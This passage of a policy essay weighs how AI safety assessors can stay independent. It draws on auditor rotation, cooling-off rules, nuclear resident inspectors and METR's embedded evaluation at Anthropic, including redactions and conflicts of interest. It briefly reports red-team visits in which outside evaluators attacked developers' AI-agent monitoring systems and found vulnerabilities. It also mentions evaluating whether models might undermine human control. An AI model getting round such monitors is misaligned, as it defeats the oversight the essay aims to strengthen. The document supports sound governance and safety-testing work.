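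A shared mission should help safety staff protect their judgment against someone who wants to release a model early for revenue. It helps much less when a respected colleague argues that an early release serves the mission by keeping a careful company ahead of careless ones. The people who care most about safety may find that argument the hardest to reject.

A profession also has members who work for other employers. An auditor who refuses to sign can point to a code that the client did not write, and she risks her licence if she gives in. AI safety researchers have no licence to lose, and the rules they can cite are mostly in a framework that their employer wrote and can revise before the next launch. Robinson wanted AI companies to hire people from aviation and nuclear power, and wanted stronger outside incentives for safety. Recruits from those industries would have learned habits of caution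 before they had any reason to admire the company.

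## Rotation and cooling-off periods

People hired from aviation or nuclear power would in time make friends at an AI company and get used to its habits. Auditors face the same problem with long-standing clients. Audit regulators respond partly by limiting how long an auditor can stay with one client, which they call rotation, and by requiring cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a gap before an auditor can return to a client, or before someone can move between an assessor and the organisation assessed.

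### The time limits for auditors

The main limits apply to audits of companies in which the public has a large stake, such as listed companies and banks. The table lists the rules from ACCA's text of the international Code, the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), and the European Union regulation reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*.

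| Rule | Who must rotate | Longest service | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Code | Partner in charge of the audit | 7 years | 5 years |
| International Code | Partner who reviews its quality | 7 years | 3 years |
| International Code | Other key partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| United States | Lead partner and reviewing partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| United States | Other audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
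| European Union | Key partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| European Union | The whole audit firm | 10 years | 4 years |

Rotating a partner ends a long relationship with the client's managers. It also gives the audit to someone who did not approve last year's accounts and can criticise them without criticising herself. The SEC called this a "fresh look". Firms are rotated as well because a new partner from the same firm still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. EU countries can extend the ten-year limit for firms to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

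A short break does not reset the Code's limit. A partner who leads an audit for four years and then takes three years off can serve only three more years. During the cooling-off period she may not advise the audit team on technical questions or deal frequently with the client's senior managers, so she can't keep running the audit unofficially.

Cooling-off periods also apply to auditors who go to work for a client. An auditor who hopes for a job with the client has a reason to please its managers, and once she is there, her old colleagues may trust her too readily. Under the US rule, an audit firm loses its independence if someone from the audit team takes a senior financial role at the client too soon. The rule covers the lead and reviewing partners and anyone else who spent more than ten hours on the audit. The gap is nominally one year, but it can last much longer because it is measured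 by audit cycles. In the SEC's example, someone who last worked on an audit in March 2003 could not take such a job until March 2005.

### What happened when partners rotated

The most encouraging evidence comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors obtain before a company publishes its accounts. Outsiders normally see only the corrected figures. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The increase in the last year suggests partners are more careful when they know someone else will soon read their files.

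The benefit of rotation seems to depend on what other checks exist. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a rotation. The improvement was greatest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. There was no improvement where legal institutions were stronger or a few large firms dominated.

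Rotation appears to add little to audit quality in the United States, where auditors already face lawsuits and regular inspections. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential regulatory data on 3,333 companies audited by six large firms between 2008 and 2014. They compared several signs of poor auditing, including later corrections to the accounts and faults found by inspectors, across each partner's five-year term. Quality did not decline over that term, and it did not generally improve when a new partner took over. The sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects on accruals, the estimated items in accounts that managers can most easily manipulate. The study could have detected a yearly change equal to 0.07% of a company's assets.

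The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to earlier accounts soon after a rotation, possibly because new partners had found old mistakes. *The Accounting Review* later published a version of the paper, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, with the same main conclusion.

A smaller American study had similar results. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), Robert Whited and his colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes that the five-year limit had clearly caused. Audits did not improve after these changes, and there was some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely. The researchers urged caution about the increase in misstatements because misstatements were rare and the sample was small.

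These American results do not show that rotation is unnecessary. No partner in either study could legally lead an audit for more than five years, so the studies have no data on longer tenures. Quality may hold up because the limit is short enough. Research on longer tenures is inconsistent. Gipper and colleagues list two studies in which audit quality fell as a partner's tenure increased, two in which it rose, and one in which it rose and then fell.

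### The cost of starting again

A new audit partner has to learn how the client makes its money, which of its managers are careless, and why her predecessor tested one warehouse and not another. In the American data, audits took about 2% more hours in a partner's first year than in her third. For large clients, the next partner often shadows the current one before taking over.

Shadowing may also explain why rotation made so little difference. A successor who spends months learning the client from her predecessor will pick up some of the predecessor's assumptions along with the facts, so a smoother handover is likely to make her view of the client less fresh.

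Replacing the whole audit firm is more disruptive than rotating the partner. Gipper and colleagues estimate that the first year after a change of firm took about 9% more hours than the first year after an ordinary partner rotation, for a fee about 15% lower. Inspectors were also roughly 14 percentage points more likely to find a serious fault in the audit. Companies often change auditors when they are already in difficulty, so the change may not have caused all of these differences.

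If managers can rotate an assessor whenever they like, rather than on a schedule, they can use rotation to get rid of her. Before its collapse, Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass off its Enron work, and KPMG removed Ronald Safran from the Xerox audit after he challenged the client's revenue accounting. A fixed term that nobody can shorten gives an assessor some protection from intimidation. However, early removal can be justified. In the American data, partners who left early for no obvious reason such as retirement were more likely to have had a severe inspection finding in their final year.

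Cooling-off periods do not always do much to restore independence. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* examined Chinese audit partners who returned to former clients after a cooling-off period. They tended to treat those clients more leniently than other partners did. Companies were also more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had just required large corrections.

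### Inspectors and examiners who work on site

Unlike auditors, who visit their clients, safety staff work every day in the same office as the people they assess. Resident inspectors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are in a similar position, since they are stationed at nuclear power plants and usually live in the surrounding towns. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) explains that the agency discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships. They could stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

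In September 2025 the commissioners approved an extension to ten years. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) cites continued difficulty in filling the posts as the reason, not any improvement in inspectors' ability to resist familiarity.

The NRC has struggled with this trade-off for decades. It once planned to move inspectors at least every five years, but did not enforce the plan because it feared many would resign. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated that each move would cost an inspector $7,700 on average, and recommended encouraging moves without requiring them. NRC (1997) reported that inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and that more of them had left the programme in each of the previous four years.

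Some less demanding measures are also available. At certain sites other than reactors, NRC (2026) requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting somewhere else "to enhance objectivity". The week away lets an inspector see that another site does not tolerate something she has stopped noticing, though it won't end a friendship at her own site. New permanent resident inspectors at these sites typically overlap with the ones they replace for about three months.

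The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. Federal law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave the agency.

The best-known account of what can go wrong comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose examiners worked inside some of the largest banks. After the financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks and a culture in which employees were afraid to contradict their superiors. One person told him that capture, in which supervisors come to adopt the outlook of those they supervise, had set in within three weeks on the job.

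That was one person's impression, but if deference can develop in weeks, a limit of five or seven years comes far too late to prevent it. Rotation would also have done little about employees' fear of their superiors, because examiners would have kept the same superiors when they moved to another bank.

### Rotation inside an AI developer

Caputo (2024) reported in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the membership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group changed every year, so the group could build little institutional memory. OpenAI has since replaced the framework that required this rotation, which may no longer be its practice.

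Caputo's more serious objection was that the company's leaders appointed the members and nothing in the framework protected them from removal. A one-year term then offers little security, especially if leaders can reappoint the members they like. He contrasted the members with the governors of the Federal Reserve, who serve staggered 14-year terms and whom a president can dismiss only for cause. Long terms make intimidation harder but allow familiarity to grow, so a developer that worries more about pressure from executives than about familiarity should choose them.

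The speed of AI development makes it difficult to copy auditors' time limits. An audit partner's five years away would cover about 17 major releases at the rate Gomez and colleagues cite, one every 110 days. An assessor returning after that long would know almost nothing about the current models. A year away would cover about three releases, which may be enough to reduce a self-review threat, since much of what she built may no longer be in use, but her friendships with colleagues would not end because the models had changed.

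The evidence from China gives developers some reason to try rotation anyway. Rotation helped most where legal institutions were weak, and no inspectorate checks AI risk assessments as thoroughly as American regulators check audits. The analogy is limited, because an auditor's skills transfer between clients much more easily than an assessor's knowledge of one company's models and tools.

Scarce expertise is the main obstacle to rotation. The NRC can send an inspector to another plant without changing her employer. A developer with two specialists in biological weapons has nowhere comparable to send them and nobody to replace them. Under the Code, an audit partner can stay beyond seven years if the firm has very few qualified people and an independent regulator grants an exemption, which may come with conditions such as regular outside review. Developers could similarly let a rare specialist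 stay, provided that an outsider regularly checks her work.

### Moves between developers, institutes and evaluators

Rotation could also happen between organisations, since safety researchers already change employers often. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, previously led AI safety at the US government's equivalent institute.

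When staff move between AI developers and outside evaluators, they spread knowledge that the evaluators could hardly get any other way. Someone who has run a developer's tests knows where those tests are weak. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging her own work and may still own the company's shares.

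*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and their auditors. Miles Brundage himself advised OpenAI on policy until 2024 and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

The American rule for auditors would work badly in AI if regulators copied it exactly, because it disqualifies the firm that loses an employee. A listed company that hires its auditor's staff too soon has to find another auditor, since the law requires an audit. Most outside evaluation of AI is voluntary, so a developer usually would not have to replace a disqualified evaluator. If METR could not review a developer for a year after the developer hired one of METR's researchers, the developer could avoid an awkward review by making a job offer.

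It would be better to restrict the person who moves. She could take the job but have no part in her new employer's dealings with her old one for a year. The evaluator would also need to change some of its tests, because she would know what they were designed to detect. The Code suggests a similar precaution, revising the audit plan when a member of the audit team joins the client.

When someone moves from an AI company to an evaluator, the evaluator could keep her off her former employer's models for a year and let her assess other companies' models immediately. Suppose 40 people can assess a particular danger and eight of them change employers each year. If each of the eight had to stay out of the whole subject for a year, a fifth of the experts would be unavailable at any time. A restriction limited to one company would waste much less of their knowledge.

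Evaluators who stay at one company for a long time can also become too familiar with its staff. The METR staff who began working inside Anthropic in 2026 are in much the same position as resident inspectors, so a limit on how long they stay would make sense for them too.

### A two-year limit for a team of six

Suppose six people at a developer test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. They stay for four years on average, with departures evenly spaced. The company now limits each person to two years. New members work at half speed for their first six months, so the team loses three months of one person's work each time someone joins.

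Suppose also that the tests contain a flaw that the existing members no longer notice, and that each new member has a 20% chance of spotting it. With three arrivals in two years, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

With six arrivals, it is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%.

| | Four-year stays | Two-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| New members each year | 1.5 | 3 |
| Average time on the team so far | 24 months | 12 months |
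| Work lost to learning | 0.375 of a person | 0.75 of a person |
| Chance of spotting the flaw within two years | 49% | 74% |

The extra staff time is 0.375 of a person, or about 6% of the team's capacity, which seems well worth it. Nearly every new model would also have at least one tester who had not worked on the previous one.

But the average does not account for what the team forgets. After two years, nobody is left who remembers why the team abandoned a certain test. A new member who never saw the original standard may also take the latest failure rate as normal, so rotation can speed up the normalisation of deviance that it should interrupt, unless the team keeps good written records. The calculation also assumes that the company can find three suitable people a year. If only one of the six can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work, the team could lose far more than 6%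 when she leaves.

The company also has to decide where people go next. An audit partner who rotates off a client goes to another client, but a safety researcher who leaves the team will probably move to another part of the same company, perhaps under a manager whose model she has just assessed. According to ACCA's text, an auditor faces a self-interest threat when she works on an audit knowing that she might later join the client. A two-year limit would put every member of the team in roughly that position. The company could reduce the threat by agreeing each person's next post in advance with a manager whose work she does not assess.

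If the team has enough specialists, it could rotate tasks among its members before rotating anyone off the team. One member could judge the results on viruses this year and those on toxins the next, while her predecessor remained available to answer questions. She could write down her own doubts about the tests before the handover began, so that her predecessor's views didn't influence them. This would disrupt the team less than the two-year limit, but it would leave the same six people working together.

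### When every replacement agrees

Rotation can replace an assessor who has friends to protect or earlier decisions to defend, but it cannot remove a belief that all the possible replacements share. A researcher who thinks the world is safer with her company in the lead may hand over to a successor who joined for the same reason and also gives the company the benefit of the doubt.

The calculation for the team of six depended on each new member having a 20% chance of seeing what the others missed. If the flaw comes from an assumption that all the candidates share, that chance is zero, however many people join. Hiring from another developer or an outside evaluator may not help much, because many of those people have worked together and read the same arguments. If three of the six new members came from outside that circle and each had the 20% chance, the team's chance of seeing the flaw would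 be 49%, the same as with half the turnover.

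## Outside evaluators working inside the company

When everyone a developer might hire or promote shares an assumption, the developer can still consult people who work for someone else. It can use secondment, lending a member of its safety staff to another organisation for a fixed period before she returns. It can also admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's but have an outside employer.

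### Lending safety staff to other organisations

Suppose a developer seconds a researcher to a government institute for a year. She tests several companies' models, learns what other people find alarming, and returns with a fresher view of her own company's tests. But the developer employs her throughout, and her shares keep vesting. She would face almost the same self-interest threat as before if the institute asked her to assess her employer's model, and a rival could reasonably object to her assessing theirs.

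Britain's Takeover Panel, which enforces the rules on company takeovers, has long taken lawyers, accountants and bankers on secondment from firms that advise on takeovers. These secondees know how deals currently work. A body that deals with many firms can keep a secondee away from her own firm's cases, but an institute that mostly studies a handful of AI developers has much less other work to give someone seconded from one of them.

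A secondee also brings knowledge back to their employer. In 2015 KPMG hired an official from the board that inspects American audit firms, and he brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to examine. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 over this and over cheating in staff training exams. That official had changed jobs permanently, but a researcher returning from a secondment at an institute would likewise know what its next tests were designed to detect.

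Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano changed employers to join government AI institutes rather than going on loan, so their moves are not evidence of how secondment would work. METR's *Updates* lists two short visits in 2026 that went in the opposite direction, from outside evaluators to AI companies. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and employees of METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both visits uncovered new vulnerabilities. A three-week visit is long enough to find faults and leaves little time to form friendships, although one person David Beim interviewed at the New York Fed thought three weeks was enough for capture.

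### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic's agreement with METR in October 2026 goes much further. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic would let outside evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

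EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

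METR pays its own people and relies on donations. It takes no money from Anthropic, but it does accept free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models.

The accountants' Code lets an audit firm lend staff to a client only briefly and under strict conditions, partly because the client then directs their work. METR's staff use Anthropic's desks but take their instructions from METR.

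Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in a category. METR may still say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

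Anthropic's earlier terms gave it far more control. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After the company commented, METR changed some wording and clarified a few points but kept its conclusions. Like OpenAI's unused power over its former employees' shares, an unused veto can still influence people, because reviewers know about it while they write.

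The table sets out three sets of terms that METR worked under or agreed to within a few months.

| Arrangement | What METR could see | What Anthropic could withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published 20 October | The internal risk report | The whole review, or any part of it |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could decline requests | Any non-public information |
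| Terms announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Information in narrow, predefined categories |

### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

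Their access let them compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August its public report described a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a criticism that an outsider with only the public report could not have made.

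In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence of independence of mind, because METR published a conclusion that its host had not reached. It is not strong evidence, since METR agreed with Anthropic on the overall level of risk.

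The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included measures of intermediate steps, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

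This was a change from METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, explained at the time that the redactions covered material such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of them affected the conclusions.

In October, two months into METR's work, Anthropic announced a right to redact only certain categories of information. It made the November redactions under a broader right to redact anything non-public, so they don't show how strictly the company will interpret the narrower categories.

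They also do not make METR fail the third party test. The imagined observer knows everything METR knew, including what Anthropic removed, and could judge whether METR had weighed it fairly. Real readers lack that information and have to trust METR's judgment, more than is ideal, as METR acknowledged.

Redaction can also distort the evidence that remains. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The details that show readers how AI speeds up research could also help competitors do the same, so even a company acting in good faith would remove much of what readers most need. A company hiding an embarrassing result could give the same reason. Only METR can tell the public which of these happened, so its right to comment on redactions is very important.

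Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision. By Brinsa's account, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

Six weeks earlier, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity had warned against relying on hidden evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for ordinary auditing. An accountant can check a company's figures against settled rules, but no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgment, which other researchers can correct only if they can see the evidence.

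Bot Mutiny also reports three disclosures about METR's independence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but the company dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. In the accountants' terms, the job offer is a self-interest threat and the possible loss of access is an intimidation threat.

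### Gyges's case against METR

AP (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group", but the third party test requires more than a good reputation. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, the blogger SE Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR does not meet that test and is not a meaningful check on the company. Gyges praised METR's professionalism and candour but argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.

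The first objection concerns friendships. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. By Gyges's account, METR has disclosed the general problem, but readers still cannot tell how many of the six people at Anthropic have close friends there, or whether any of those friends made the models under review.

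Gyges goes too far in suggesting that these ties would automatically disqualify an auditor. The accountants' Code bans some family and financial relationships, but it treats other close relationships as threats that a firm has to evaluate. A friendship with someone in Anthropic's sales department would matter far less than one with the head of alignment. METR could answer much of this objection by excluding people with close friends on the relevant teams from the placement and reporting that it had done so.

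Gyges also compares METR to an auditor who lived in the client's house and had an executive who married the client's sister. This confuses METR with its funders. Karnofsky was the housemate who married the sister, and he ran Open Philanthropy, not METR. Christiano, who lived in the same house, founded METR's parent organisation. These are real connections in METR's history, but they don't tie Anthropic to the people now assessing it.

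METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are not much different from cash. The tokens used for evaluations are more like an auditor's access to the client's ledgers, since METR cannot test a model without running it. But when METR uses Anthropic's tokens for its own research, they are closer to a gift, and under the Code an auditor may accept a gift from a client only if its value is trivial.

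METR could probably afford to remove this threat by paying for the tokens it uses in its own research and accepting free tokens only for testing the model under assessment. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If it spent $5 million a year on tokens for its own research, one year's spending would be 7% of that sum.

Gyges argues that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded METR indirectly. Its main funders have invested in Anthropic. According to Gyges, it paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would go but admits having no proof. METR does not name Coefficient Giving or RAND among its funders, but its list is incomplete.

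METR lists among its supporters the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule matters because Anthropic's staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity, and some of them would presumably like to fund AI evaluation. But the rule doesn't cover investors who aren't employees, and METR's best protection against pressure from any one supporter is probably that it has many others.

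Gyges considers METR far too small for the job and jokes that its relevant staff might not fill a poker table. The joke is unfair, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff, but six people still have to check a company of about 5,300. This difference in size limits how much METR can check, but not its impartiality.

Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access is arguably the strongest objection, though Gyges gives it the least weight. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its resident examiners away, Anthropic can end METR's access, and it has already shown that it can drop part of an agreed investigation. This matters even if nobody threatens METR, because its staff know that much of their work depends on companies letting them in.

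On these facts, an informed observer would have little reason to worry about payments from Anthropic, but more reason to worry about friendships and about what METR might leave unsaid to keep its access. METR's public criticism of the redactions suggests that wanting to keep its access has not silenced it, but a milder report would have looked equally independent to anyone who could not see the evidence. METR would probably fail the standard for a listed company's auditor.

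### Rules for evaluators' conflicts of interest

METR fares better under Anthropic's scaling policy, which forbids outside reviewers from having financial, family, romantic or household ties to the company. In its October announcement, Anthropic added that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. The policy's list of forbidden ties does not include friendship or sharing a research centre, so METR could follow the policy exactly without resolving Gyges's first objection.

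METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies, as it did with the job offer. But disclosure has limits. In the experiment with jars of money, people who knew about an adviser's conflict still allowed too little for it, and a reader who learns that one METR employee turned down a job at Anthropic cannot estimate how much that affected the assessment. The review by a colleague was a better safeguard because it could correct the assessment itself.

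Job offers will remain a problem while developers pay so well. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at the leading AI companies, but a salary cannot match the value of the shares Anthropic's employees hold.

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for the whole field. The table compares some of them with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Proposed rule | METR's work at Anthropic |
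|---|---|
| Disclose all financial relationships | METR names many of its funders and discloses that it receives free tokens |
| Use standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor | Reviews published 16 days apart had different terms |
| Find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company | Donors pay METR |
| Let auditors choose their methods and criteria | METR chose its methods, but Anthropic could refuse it evidence |

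Standard terms for evaluators would probably help most. A company can now offer one evaluator full access and another a contract that gives the company many vetoes, so readers have to check the details of each report to judge how far to trust it. If every evaluator insisted on the same terms, a company could not avoid them by choosing a more accommodating one.

The proposal would also let companies redact the public version of a report while giving the full text to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Under this rule, people outside Anthropic's management could have read the missing evidence in November and judged whether the redactions were fair. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American audit firms. It could investigate friendships and job offers in confidence, which readers of a public report cannot do.

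Some of the proposal's contributors have an interest in the growth of auditing because they work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain money or influence from it. However, several of the rules they propose would also restrict them.

AEF-1 is a more modest standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in a single evaluation, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe what a mature auditing profession would need. METR contributed to AEF-1, so an evaluator that meets the standard may have helped decide how demanding it is. Accountants also helped write their own rules, but a regulator now enforces them in the United States.

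Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from the companies they assess. METR accepts none, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in older industries. Paid evaluation creates the self-interest threat that troubled the SEC. But a field that relied on donations might never grow large enough to examine every developer, and it would have to please its donors. A levy on all developers, paid out to evaluators by a separate body, would avoid both problems, because evaluators would not need donations and no company could stop paying an evaluator that had criticised it.

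### What an evaluator gains by moving in

An evaluator who works inside a company learns more and may become less willing to criticise it. Suppose an evaluator working from a distance finds 30% of the serious faults in a company's risk assessments and reports 95% of those she finds. The public then hears about

0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%

of the faults. An embedded evaluator finds 70%, but because of friendships or fear for her access, she reports only 80% of them:

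0.70 × 0.80 = 56%.

The embedded evaluator is far more useful, even though she withholds a fifth of what she finds. She would have to withhold about three-fifths before the distant evaluator became more useful.

The embedded evaluator's advantage shrinks if the public trusts her less. Suppose the public believes 90% of the distant evaluator's reports but only half of the embedded evaluator's. It then hears about and believes about 26% of faults with the distant evaluator and 28% with the embedded one. If redactions reduce belief in the embedded evaluator's reports to 40%, her figure falls to about 22%, which is lower than the distant evaluator's.

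| | Distant evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Embedded, with heavy redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Found faults reported | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Reports believed | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Faults the public hears about and believes | 26% | 28% | 22% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company that wants public trust should care how much it redacts. They also leave out a benefit of closeness that does not depend on trust. A company can repair a fault as soon as an evaluator points it out, even if nobody outside the company would have believed her. METR's questions during the 2025 pilot review led to such a repair by exposing a mistaken belief about training.

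Sharing secrets with outside evaluators also creates a security risk. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for models that were already public, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place they could be stolen from, so a developer has a legitimate reason to keep some evidence on its own premises.

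An outside evaluator can get some of the benefits of working both inside and outside the company by dividing the work among its staff. Those inside would collect the evidence, and colleagues who had never worked there would write the conclusions. If the material is secret, these colleagues could read it in a secure room without joining meetings or befriending the company's employees. They would understand the evidence less well than those who collected it, and the two groups might disagree, but reporting the disagreement would give readers a useful warning.

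Making access harder to withdraw would help too. A listed American company that dismisses its auditor has to announce the change within days and describe any recent disagreements. It must also file a letter in which the auditor states whether it accepts that description. Anthropic could promise to do the same if it ended METR's access, which would hardly constrain it unless it wanted to remove METR quietly. A legal right of access would be stronger than a promise. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic hopes to publish proposals by 15 December 2026 for how governments could help fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

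## What would show that safety staff judge independently

Even with a legal right to read an assessor's files and sit in on her meetings, an outside evaluator would have to infer from her conduct whether she was independent in fact. The evidence might include findings that hurt the company, advice that managers overruled, agreement with outside reviewers, and resignations, but the public usually sees only approvals.

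### Ten approvals in a row

Suppose an independent reviewer would refuse 10% of releases and a compromised reviewer only 2%. The chances that each would approve ten releases in a row are

- independent reviewer: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%
- compromised reviewer: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

The run of approvals is therefore about 2.3 times as likely to come from the compromised reviewer. Someone who started with even odds should now think there is a 70% chance that the reviewer is compromised, which is grounds for suspicion but far from proof. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 36 straight approvals, or nearly eleven years at one major release every 110 days.

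One refusal is stronger evidence than several approvals, because the independent reviewer is five times as likely as the compromised one to refuse any given release. After nine approvals and one refusal, the odds are about 2.3 to 1 that the reviewer is independent. But a compromised reviewer who understood this could refuse one unimportant release and appear much more independent.

Real records are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many releases should have been refused. If all ten models were safe, even a perfect reviewer would approve all ten. A reviewer who works closely with the builders may also get faults fixed before the formal decision, so her influence would not show up as a refusal. Researchers who studied audit partners in China avoided a similar problem by using records of the corrections that auditors obtained before publication. A developer could similarly record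 every model version that assessors sent back and every risk rating that changed between the first draft and the final report.

### Findings that hurt the company

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included an embarrassing admission that the filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

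Someone at Anthropic had to notice this gap and write it down, and others had to agree to publish it, which is some evidence of candour. However, the company's policy already required it to report noteworthy departures from the protections it had described, and the gap had closed months earlier. Admitting a past mistake is also easier than telling executives that next week's launch is too dangerous.

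OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra had more immediate consequences. Astra was the first model to be rated "Critical," the highest capability rating in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also paused training in August 2026, but its own documents show that the pause did not come after safety staff gave the rating.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI paused only the internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its answers. It gave the Hugging Face break-in and the preliminary evidence about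 Astra as reasons for slowing down. The largest planned run was still on hold.

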